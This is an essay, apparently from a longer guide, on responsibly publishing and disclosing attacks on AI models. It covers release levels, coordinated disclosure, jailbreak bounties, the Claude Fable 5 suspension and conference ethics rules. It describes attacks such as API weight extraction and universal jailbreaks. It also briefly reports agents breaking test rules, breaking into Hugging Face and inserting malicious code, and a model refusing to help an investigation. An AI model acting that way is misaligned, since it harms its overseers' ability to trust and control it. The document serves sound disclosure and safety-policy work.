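Research on a model's internals can be risky even when nobody builds an attack. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a model's weights and activations produce its behaviour. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) considered whether the field's findings might speed up work on more powerful models more than work on making those models safe.

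Hobbhahn and Chan found that work on particular networks had contributed to very few advances in capability. This only partly reassured them, because the field might have been too immature to be useful for anything, and better tools would probably help with both safety and capability. They therefore recommend publishing most work widely, but first showing findings with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations. They add that a handful of decisions will probably account for most of the effect, so a team that has published five minor results without trouble has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

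The researchers they consulted disagreed. Nate Soares's ideal was a large community that shares its findings only internally and promises not to use them to build stronger models. Neel Nanda thought the choice of research mattered more than the rules for publishing it, and that newcomers worried far too much about accidentally advancing capabilities. Stephen Casper noted that many techniques for making models easier to understand also make them perform worse, which is a reason to publish those techniques.

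The replies to the post were just as divided. James Payor thought people overestimated the benefits of publishing beyond a local group. One commenter admired a well-known line of work on circuits inside language models but thought publishing it had been harmful because it helped inspire attempts to design better architectures. Another replied that interpretability tools, like other software, improve when thousands of people use them and complain about them, so secrecy would hold them back. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* supports the idea that such work affects capabilities. It credits sustained study of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate different parts of a text, with many fundamental improvements, although much of that study may have been informal.

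Publishing where a safeguard is located inside a model can help people disable it. But people already remove safeguards from open-weight models by fine-tuning, so another method usually adds little misuse. The case for delaying publication is stronger if a finding makes removal much easier or defeats a protection built to survive fine-tuning. Treating all research on model internals with caution would slow a lot of harmless work.

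### When consequences and duties conflict

The calculation above is based only on the consequences of publishing. Some people think researchers also have duties that do not depend on consequences, such as a duty to tell people about risks that affect them. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) presents dilemmas in which the two approaches lead to different answers.

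In one scenario, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can update the device, but patients still rely on it and new patients are still receiving it. By assumption, no one will ever exploit the flaw, and the field would learn nothing from hearing about it. The researchers must tell either everyone or no one, because a warning to enough doctors would leak.

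A consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, would keep the flaw secret. Disclosure would prevent no attacks, but it would frighten patients, and some might refuse or remove a device that adds ten years to their lives. Someone who reasons from duties and rights would disclose it, because patients are entitled to make an informed decision about what is in their bodies. Kohno and colleagues don't say who is right. They hope that people who disagree about a paper will notice when they are using different kinds of moral reasoning, and they warn researchers not to pick whichever kind justifies what they already wanted to do.

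An open-weight model resembles the implant in that its developer can't repair the copies already in use. But attackers might actually exploit a model's flaw, and Lent and colleagues point out that people can usually replace a language model fairly easily. The implant dilemma is also hard because knowing about the flaw harms the patients. Most of the danger in publishing an attack on a model comes from the details, so researchers can usually tell users that a safeguard fails, and roughly how often, without telling them how to defeat it.

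This does not remove the conflict completely, because a skilled attacker may need only to hear that an attack is possible. But it still lets researchers who withhold their code warn people who depend on the safeguard. Deciding against publishing a method is not a good reason to let a business keep believing that its filter works.

### How much to release

Researchers can choose among several levels of release. Their choice affects attackers as well as reviewers and later researchers, who need enough material to check a result.

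| Release | What reviewers can check | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full code and successful inputs | Almost everything, including whether the code followed the rules of the test | A working attack that takes little skill to use |
| Code without the successful inputs | Whether the method produces similar results when they run it | The method, but they must supply a model and computing time |
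| General description and results | The reasoning, the statistics and the choice of comparisons | The idea and the knowledge that it works |
| Gated access | Everything, if the reviewers are among those approved | Only what is in the public description, unless someone leaks the rest |
| Withholding | Nothing | Nothing from the researchers, though they may find it themselves |

**Full code** is the most useful to other scientists. Lent and colleagues recommend releasing working code when appropriate, because attackers will make time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are usually busy with other things. They cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers exploited more than half of a group of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. That finding supports giving defenders good tools, but also shows how little time they may have once an attack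 is public.

The case for sharing code is stronger when an agent wrote the attack. A reader could not have told from a general description of the algorithm that one of the Claudini agents had broken the rules of its test. Reviewers should therefore see the code and the record of the agent's run, even if the public does not.

Releasing the **code without the successful inputs** keeps most of this benefit. Other researchers can run the method on harmless targets, as the Claudini team did when it made a model print a single word. An attacker still has to generate inputs that work on a particular model, which is a small obstacle for someone with suitable hardware but a large one for someone who only wanted something to paste into a chat window. Other researchers seldom learn much from the inputs, and a paper almost never needs to include the model's dangerous answers.

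In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned that a **general description** would mostly help capable attackers, because less capable ones need the code. AI assistants have weakened this distinction, because they can write much of the code from a description, as GPT-4 did for Carlini. Leaving out the code still makes misuse harder, as the advantage of a ready-made library showed, but researchers should expect it to delay attackers for less time than it once did. The harm to science has not shrunk in the same way, because reviewers who receive only a description still have to trust that the experiment happened as described.

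With **gated access**, researchers publish a description of the attack but give the code only to people they have checked. Grover's developers at first shared their larger models only with researchers who requested them by email, then released them to everyone several months later. Gated access suits an attack that defenders need to study but that people could easily use against real services, such as one that defeats a widely used filter.

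However, a small university group that controls access to its code may not be able to tell real defenders from impostors, or may favour people it knows. Happe and colleagues warn that gatekeepers can limit access unfairly and block urgent defensive work. In their example, which concerns access to models rather than code, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's preferred hosted model refused to help with the investigation. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model instead. A research group that restricts access to its code should at least say who can apply and how quickly it will answer.

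A group can also release its work in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 by releasing the smaller versions first. For an attack, researchers can publish a description first and the code later. Waiting helps if, for example, developers are training a new version of the model or businesses are replacing a filter. If nobody is going to act in the meantime, waiting only postpones the risk. Other people may also end the delay by reproducing the work, as the Brown students did with GPT-2.

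Complete **withholding** is hard to justify for most academic attacks because it leaves everyone who relies on the safeguard unaware of the flaw. Lent and colleagues note that the security community has largely rejected secrecy as a defence because it is hard to maintain and makes people feel safer than they are. Withholding makes more sense when an attack would lead to severe harm, has no workable fix and is unlikely to occur to anyone else. Even then, the researchers can tell a trusted body such as a computer emergency response team, which handles flaws that have no obvious owner.

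In the interpretability debate, Casper advised that researchers should often avoid work that would be too risky to publish. This is sensible for a university, where students need publications and many people have access to the files. A group that expects to keep its main result secret should ask whether it could learn the same thing from a harmless target, or whether an organisation with better security should do the experiment instead.

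## Reporting a flaw to the model's developer

Researchers who find a flaw are expected to report it first to the people who can fix it, whatever they later decide to publish. In software security, this procedure is called coordinated disclosure. It works well when one company is responsible for the flaw and can fix it, which is the case for only some attacks on AI models.

### How software security handles a flaw

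Researchers and software makers quarrelled for years before they settled on coordinated disclosure. It now has an international standard, ISO 29147, and usually runs in five steps:

1. Find: the researcher gathers enough evidence for someone else to reproduce the flaw, and goes no further than that.
2. Report: the researcher tells the software's maker (the vendor) privately and usually proposes a date for publication.
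3. Confirm: the vendor reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. Fix: the vendor prepares a repair while the researcher keeps quiet. This agreed delay is the embargo, and it often lasts about 90 days.
5. Publish: the researcher, the vendor or both together describe the flaw and explain how users can protect themselves.

Lent and colleagues describe the report as a best effort, so a researcher has to try to reach the vendor but does not have to succeed. They also discuss a dilemma from Kohno, Acar and Loh that arises when researchers wait too long to report. A reviewer finds that an anonymous manuscript reveals a severe flaw in software made by the reviewer's employer. Warning the employer would protect its customers but break the confidentiality of peer review. The researchers could have spared the reviewer this choice by reporting the flaw before submitting the paper.

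Many flaws affect more than one vendor. If a dozen products contain the same faulty component and one vendor releases its patch early, attackers can study the patch and go after the other eleven. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has been a go-between in such cases since 1988. It takes the report, works with all the affected vendors on fixes and publishes an advisory once the fixes are in place. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both test AI models for weaknesses, point out that this arrangement stops any single vendor from keeping a finding quiet for good. They want AI developers to adopt something similar.

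### What changes when the flaw is in a model

A software flaw is usually in code that somebody maintains. But an AI product may combine one company's model with another's filter and a third's software, and a prompt injection can depend on all three. An outside researcher may not be able to tell whose part failed.

A flaw in a model is also harder to confirm than a software bug. A vendor can usually trigger a software bug at will, but a jailbreak may work on only two attempts in ten, and a hosted model may change between the report and the developer's test. A useful report therefore gives the model version, the date, the number of attempts and how the researcher judged success. If an AI agent found the flaw, a person should reproduce it before reporting it. Anthropic requires a working demonstration in its security bounty and warns participants that it may close AI-written reports that are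 false or merely theoretical.

The developer may also not accept that the flaw exists. In May 2026 a researcher named Green disclosed a weakness in how several providers handled reasoning traces, the working notes that a model writes before its answer. According to Green, the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. Another team then used the weakness to extract the contents of traces that people had posted in public datasets. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) lists 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords, among the results. The team sent the providers full technical details and its early findings, and also told Microsoft and Hugging Face. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the team could no longer carry out the attack. Real passwords were probably more persuasive than a general warning,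 though the later report may just have reached different people.

Repairs to models are often partial. A developer can train a filter to block a reported technique, but a reworded version may get through, and a stricter filter blocks more legitimate requests. The same technique may also work on models that several companies trained separately, and each company has to find its own repair because there is no shared component to replace. An embargo on a flaw in an open-weight model can't last until every user is safe, because nobody can recall the copies already in use.

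### A disclosure that worked

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that recovers the last layer of a hosted model's weights using only ordinary paid queries, and they give an unusually full account of how they reported it. They copied this layer from two small OpenAI models for less than $20 and estimated that the same attack on a version of GPT-3.5 would cost under $2,000. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable.

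The team got OpenAI's approval before it extracted any weights. It tested the attack on five OpenAI models because they were the only commercial models for which it could get advance permission. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind and one member worked at OpenAI, which must have made it easier to find the right person to ask. A doctoral student who writes to a general support address would probably wait longer for an answer.

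The team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the dates. The researchers had known about the method since 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the services behind products like ChatGPT. They built a working version in November and notified every service they knew to be vulnerable in December. They also notified several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variation of the attack worked there.

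Carlini and colleagues then waited 90 days, which they call the standard period. Google changed its service after that, OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, and the team published its paper the same month. Both companies restricted using two request options together. The team had found the attack about ten times cheaper with both options, so the restriction made it much more expensive but not impossible. The companies could have removed one of the options completely, but it had legitimate uses. Anthropic had never offered that option and was not vulnerable.

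The team published its method in full but withheld some of its results. It left out the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request, although OpenAI confirmed privately that the team's figures were correct. It published the sizes of three older models that OpenAI had retired. To keep the weights secure, the team never tried to copy the last layer of the newer models, and it deleted all the data from the attack.

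This division suited the case because other researchers needed the method to test their own systems, and hardly anyone needed the exact size of GPT-3.5. The paper also argues that the flaw would have existed whether or not anyone reported it. The Claudini team later made the same argument about its own findings, but the argument has better support in the earlier case, because another group discovered the same flaw at about the same time and the affected companies had already responded.

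The case was also easy in some ways, because both companies hosted the models themselves and the threat to their trade secrets gave them a strong commercial reason to act. That reason is weaker for a jailbreak, which mostly endangers people outside the company.

### Where researchers can send a jailbreak

AI companies treat jailbreaks differently from ordinary security flaws. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's security bounty exclude jailbreaks, for which the company gives a separate email address. For flaws the rules do cover, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three working days and never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. It also supports researchers' right to publish, provided they agree on the timing with the company.

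Both Anthropic and OpenAI pay selected researchers for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests instead of just one. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* both concentrate on biology, and participants in both have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The companies' other channels have different terms:

| Channel | What it accepts | Terms |
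|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed answers to a set of harmful questions | By application; up to $35,000 each; confidentiality covers even repaired jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that unlock help with cyberattacks | Open to anyone; unpaid; no confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | One prompt that gets answers to all five test questions | By application; $25,000 for the first full success; confidentiality covers prompts, outputs, findings and messages |
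| OpenAI's safety bounty | Flaws with a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse | Excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily found information |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Ordinary security flaws | Jailbreaks excluded |

The terms of the biology bounties favour the companies. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to reveal a jailbreak, the test questions or anything about the filters. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. It uses an internal rubric to decide how much to pay for a jailbreak, at its sole discretion.

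Anthropic follows a different timetable for flaws that it finds in other people's software. It aims to publish the details of serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45 days, or once there is a patch. Models are harder to repair than ordinary software, which justifies a longer but still limited wait before publishing jailbreaks.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is much closer to what software researchers are used to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that participants may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after the US government forced Fable 5 offline.

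Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that Google has said it excludes jailbreaks because fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies on the reporting buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Both claims are partly right. Fixing one technique at a time will not make a model secure, as the tests by Nasr and colleagues showed. But developers can quickly train a filter to stop a known technique, and Google could accept urgent reports while it works on the general problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's buttons and found that a user can mark a reply as unsafe or complain that it is illegal. Neither button let them describe how the jailbreak worked or came with a promise that anyone would act.

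SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. One case is little evidence of how the company treats reports in general, but a warning this serious should have got a human response.

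He and Gleave suspect that some companies prefer not to answer because a written record of a known danger could help people who later sue them. They also write that researchers who are outside the bounties or refuse to sign have no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak. That is too strong in Anthropic's case, because its bounty rules include an email address. But Anthropic wrote its promises about replies and publication for security flaws, and it is unclear whether they cover a jailbreak sent to this address.

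### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak report led to the worldwide suspension of two AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Decoder reported that the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees and that the company publicly disputed the government's view of the jailbreak.

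The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters blocked as a precaution.

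Although Anthropic judged the finding minor, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had a lot at stake in the dispute, so its judgement that the finding was minor needs independent support. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But that judgement covers the safeguards as a whole, and it was Anthropic that reported it to the public.

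The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no common way to measure it. Software security has for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate the severity of flaws. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, through which it gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for cyber defence.

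### How the severity scale works

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A grader scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts' work | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
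| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two and takes little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

The grader adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is graded CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the grader can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include an output that is dangerous in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with another unfixed flaw that makes both worse.

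Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would get a severe rating. A model that found it today would get CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it and attackers would gain nothing.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was close to nothing, so the finding would have rated at or near the bottom of the scale. That rating favors the company that led the drafting of the scale. Rating by capability gain is still sensible, but every improvement in freely available models lowers the rating of jailbreaks in all other models, even though the total danger has gone up.

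The discoverability criterion can work against researchers, because publishing a technique raises its score and so gives a developer an argument for keeping it secret. The other criteria fit academic attacks on open-weight models fairly well, and the provision for slow repairs would apply to nearly all of them. But the developer still assigns the score, and the scale covers only cyberattacks, so it can't be used to rate a method of getting biological information out of a model.

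### The case for confidentiality and the case for limits

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. Anyone who reads about a jailbreak before the developer fixes it can use it. Even after the fix, the jailbreak may work on another company's model, or on the same model if the attacker changes it slightly. The test questions in a biology bounty are sensitive, and details of the filters would help an attacker prepare. Anthropic also gives bounty participants free access to a copy of its latest model for testing, which it would be less willing to do if they could publish whatever they found.

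These reasons justify keeping the working prompts, the dangerous answers and the test questions secret, but not the existence of a universal jailbreak or how long the company took to repair it. If a repaired jailbreak may still work on other developers' models, those developers need to hear about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the present agreements don't make clear whether a participant may tell them.

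Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Some researchers evidently won't sign one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online comment from someone who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the agreement was a lot to ask. Others post their jailbreaks on social media, which confidentiality is supposed to prevent.

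Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes now:

- Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. They should also allow reports to governments and to other affected developers.
- Each developer should publish its rubric for severe jailbreaks, and an independent expert should hear appeals. If the company overrules the expert, its leadership should have to sign off, and the case should count in published statistics.
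- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreaks and repairs with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement for this, and they want it to publish how much its members use it.

A longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software flaws. It would check each sender's identity, grade each jailbreak on a common scale and notify all the affected developers and government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, it would pay the researcher a bounty from a fund that the developers provide and help them publish. It would also publish how often people jailbreak each model and how long fixes take.

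Both men have an interest in the matter. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, the training programme that also took part in *Claudini*, and has reported jailbreaks himself, although he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. Outside testers would gain credit, money and influence from these changes. But FAR.AI also depends on developers' goodwill, which gives Gleave a reason to treat them fairly.

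The agreements are easy to change, and the case for narrowing them is strong. The clearing house would be more difficult. It would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal, and it would need biologists and chemists to judge whether a model's answers were correct. It could also receive a large number of reports. Research by one of the essay's authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

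A deadline would also put less pressure on AI developers than it does on software vendors. A vendor knows that the details of a flaw will be published when the embargo ends, even if the patch isn't finished. But no responsible researcher would publish a working method for getting weapons instructions from a model, so an AI developer could miss the deadline and expect few consequences. The statistics on repair times might be the most useful part of the proposal, since a clearing house could publish them without helping attackers.

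### Earlier proposals and first steps

Before the essay appeared, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, called for standard reports of AI flaws and for disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and protect researchers from legal action. It also called for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Researchers who use it don't have to find the right contact at each company, and their reports go through an intermediary with decades of experience. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and note that it works only if developers choose to respond.

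Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the US government is also setting up a clearing house, but for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part in it and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

Developers already do part of what the essay asks for. Anthropic's cyber programme has the open entry and freedom to publish that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for other kinds of jailbreak. OpenAI has made its biology bounty more continuous by accepting applications on a rolling basis and moving the programme from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 without asking earlier applicants to reapply. Participants still have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The severity scale is a public rubric of the kind the essay asks for, although it is a draft and covers only cyberattacks.

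### When the model is open or nobody replies

A report to the developer of an open-weight model is still worthwhile, because the developer can correct the next version and warn users of the current one. But the researcher should also contact others who can act sooner. Companies that run the model as a service can put an extra filter in front of it, and a site that distributes the weights can add a warning to the download page. Makers of similar models can test whether the attack works on theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also encourages researchers to work with other AI organisations.

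Sometimes a flaw affects too many parties to contact. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that recovers the settings a business has chosen for generating text with a language model. The flaw was in products that many businesses had built on models such as GPT-3, and the research team decided it could not reach them all. The team experimented only on its own systems and used the paper to warn everyone. The paper also proposes a countermeasure and reports that it changed text quality only slightly in tests.

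A countermeasure is particularly useful when publication is the only warning, because it lets readers respond to the flaw. The team's decision was reasonable for an attack that exposes a company's settings. Before publishing an attack that defeats a safety filter, researchers should at least try to contact the largest users and CERT/CC. The number of users is an easy excuse for not contacting any, but a few dozen emails can cover a large share of the people at risk.

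An embargo on publishing a flaw in an open-weight model, like a delay in releasing code, is worth keeping only while someone is working on a corrected version or an extra filter.

When a developer does not answer, the researcher needs a schedule that does not depend on the developer's cooperation. Suppose a university group finds an attack on an open-weight filter that many businesses use. The group's first message could include the evidence, propose publication in 90 days and ask for a reply within two weeks. If the developer does not reply, the group could try its security address and anyone they know there. After a month, the group could send the report to CERT/CC, through FLARE-AI if that is easier, and warn the businesses it has identified. On day 90, it could publish the failure rate and advice for users, but withhold the attack code if businesses are still replacing the filter. Apart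 from the 90 days, these intervals are suggestions. The group should keep a dated copy of every message, because reviewers and the developer may later ask what the group did.

A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions calls for more caution. The researcher can tell a government body that tests models, such as CAISI or the UK's AISI, without waiting for the developer's deadline to pass. If the developer still does nothing, the researcher can say publicly that the safeguard fails and that the developer has not responded, without explaining how to get past the safeguard.

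All of this assumes that the researcher is still free to disclose the flaw. Someone who has signed a bounty program's confidentiality agreement and submitted a jailbreak there first may no longer be allowed to report it to CERT/CC or another developer. Reading the terms before submitting is therefore worthwhile, particularly if the same attack works on models from several companies.

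## Ethics review by universities and conferences

Researchers mostly decide for themselves how to contain an agent, what to release and whom to warn. University ethics boards and conference reviewers are the outsiders most likely to check these decisions. An ethics board can stop a project before it starts, but it often has no authority over an attack on an AI model. Conference reviewers can reject a paper about such an attack only after the research is done.

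### What an ethics board examines

Ethics boards grew out of medicine, after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American researchers left hundreds of Black men untreated. A board therefore looks mainly at what a study does to its participants. It checks whether they understand what they are agreeing to, whether the researchers will keep their data confidential and whether anyone needs extra protection. The extended version of *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez et al., 2025) explains that the United States requires a board's approval for all government-funded research on human subjects, and that American universities generally require it for other such research. Elsewhere, review may be voluntary, depend on the funding source or not exist.

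Research that attacks a downloaded model usually has no human participants. Researchers run the model on their own machines and count how often a safeguard fails, so there is nobody to ask for consent and the ethics board has nothing to review. The people at risk rely on the same safeguard elsewhere and are not subjects of the study.

A dispute over the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, showed how wide this gap can be. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the project, without asking its developers, to test whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading security conferences, accepted their paper for 2021. During peer review, the researchers were told to consult their ethics board, which decided that the work did not involve human subjects.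 The developers objected, and the paper was withdrawn. AISI's agent did something similar in July 2026, when it tried to get malicious code into a public project.

Some attack projects clearly need review by an ethics board, including studies that recruit people to write jailbreaks or rate disturbing answers, and attacks that could reveal personal information from a model's training data. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) goes further and recommends involving the board whenever an attack agent reaches its target over the public internet, even if the target is a test system built for the purpose. That is a reasonable rule after the incidents of 2026, because an agent that can reach the test system may also be able to reach a stranger's computer.

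Boards may not be much help with technical questions. Security researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that most boards lack the expertise to advise on technical study designs, and one said that an answer commonly takes about three months. Applicants can also be at fault. Another researcher had seen people tell their board as little as possible to get an easy approval. An application for an agent experiment should at least explain that the agent acts on its own and list whatever it could reach outside the laboratory. If the board then replies that the project is outside its remit, the group has learned that a particular rule doesn't apply, but it has learned little about whether the project is ethical.

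### The Menlo principles applied to one attack

The Menlo Report of 2012 adapted older principles for medical research to computing, where a study can affect far more people much faster, including people who never took part. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. The US Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report archived without naming a replacement, but most leading security conferences still refer to it.

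Consider again a university group that attacks its own copy of an open-weight filter that many businesses use.

**Respect for persons** covers informed consent and the protection of vulnerable people. The experiment has no participants, but students may have to read disturbing requests and should be able to decline. The businesses' customers have not agreed to any extra risk that publication creates, and the group has no practical way to ask them. The lack of consent is a reason to warn the businesses, which can act on their customers' behalf, but it doesn't rule out publication.

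Under **beneficence**, the group weighs harms against benefits and tries to reduce the harms. Publishing the attack shows businesses that their filter is weak and gives other researchers a stronger test for new defences, but it also gives attackers a method they might not have found. The earlier calculation of the value of publishing applies this principle.

**Justice** concerns who bears the burden and who gets the benefit. A large company can add a second filter within days of a warning, but a small charity that chose the open-weight filter because it was free may have nobody who can replace it. The group could reduce this unfairness by including advice that a non-specialist can follow.

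**Respect for law and public interest** covers complying with laws, such as those on data protection. Happe and Cito also place coordinated disclosure and openness about misuse under this principle, so the group should report the flaw to the filter's developer and describe in its paper how someone could misuse the attack.

An ethics board would probably ask only about the students. Most of the concerns in this example involve people outside the laboratory and arise from the publication rather than the experiment.

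### What USENIX Security requires

USENIX, a computing association, runs the USENIX Security Symposium, another of the four leading conferences. It has the most detailed ethics rules of the four. Every paper for the August 2026 meeting needed an appendix titled "Ethical Considerations", for which authors had one page on top of the 13 allowed for the main text. By default it had to cover four matters:

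- **Stakeholders.** Authors consider everyone the work might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself.
- **Effects.** For each stakeholder, authors describe the effects of doing the research separately from the effects of publishing it, both now and in the future. Harm includes violations of rights that cause no damage, such as studying data that people expected to stay private.
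- **Mitigations.** Authors explain what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain.
- **Decision.** Authors give their reasons for going ahead with the research and, separately, for publishing it.

In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) list common stakeholders and work through examples from their own laboratory. They count attackers as stakeholders because attackers may use the results. They note, for example, that attackers could use a tool for finding flaws in the network software of small devices to find unknown flaws in other products. This is also the main worry about a general method for attacking AI models.

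For the group attacking the filter, the analysis might look like this:

| Stakeholder | Effect of the experiment | Effect of publication | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter's developer | None | Has to work on a repair; may lose customers | Report the flaw before submitting the paper |
| Businesses that use the filter | None | More harmful requests get through | Warn the largest; hold back the code while they replace the filter |
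| The businesses' customers | None | Some may suffer from the misuse | Publish the failure rate so that businesses don't overtrust the filter |
| Attackers | None | Learn a method they may not have found | Leave out the inputs that worked |
| The research team | Reads disturbing material | May face complaints or legal threats | Let junior members decline; take advice |
| Other users of the university's cluster | Lose time or data if the agent misbehaves | None | Reserve a machine and limit the agent's permissions |

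The group could then explain that it ran the experiment because the attack touched only its own machines, and that it is publishing the failure rate because businesses need to know. It would also have to admit that some businesses will never hear the warning and keep using the old filter.

USENIX does not allow authors to justify a procedure by citing an earlier paper that used it, because the balance of harms and benefits changes with technology. An ethics board's approval isn't enough either, because boards are not expected to know the norms of security research. Like Kohno and colleagues, USENIX warns against choosing a moral theory to fit a conclusion. If a judgement based on consequences conflicts with one based on people's rights, researchers should explain which they followed and why. USENIX also reminds authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not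 to publish it.

The conference also expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it. It may reject a paper if the authors did not report the flaw before submission and give no convincing reason. The conference's schedule fits a 90-day embargo fairly well. If a group reported a flaw on February 5, 2026, the second-round deadline, its 90 days would have ended on May 6, about a week before the conference announced its decisions. First-round papers normally appeared online early in the year, but authors could ask USENIX to hold a paper back until the conference opened on August 12.

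Experiments on hosted models need more explanation. USENIX asks researchers to consider what their queries cost the provider and whether those queries could disrupt service for others, and to make the experiment smaller where possible. Authors who broke a provider's terms of service must at least have weighed the risks and concluded that doing so was appropriate, though they may leave some or all of the details out of the paper.

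Rules on sharing code can instead push groups toward releasing an attack. USENIX expects authors to make their code and data available when they submit. It accepts reasons for withholding them, including the risk that someone will use an attack before defences are in place. But it makes acceptance conditional on whatever the authors shared at submission staying publicly available. Reviewers most need to see the code when an agent wrote the attack, and a group that shows it to them could be committing itself to full release. Another passage in the same rules suggests that authors may explain why code will not be available after publication. The two passages are hard to reconcile, so a group that wants reviewers but not the public to see its code should ask the chairs before submitting.

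### How other conferences differ

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 calls for papers of six security conferences. The table shows their findings for the four leading conferences, which include the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). "Conditional" means the item is encouraged but not required, or applies only to some papers.

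| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Stakeholder analysis | Required | Not listed | Conditional | Not listed |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
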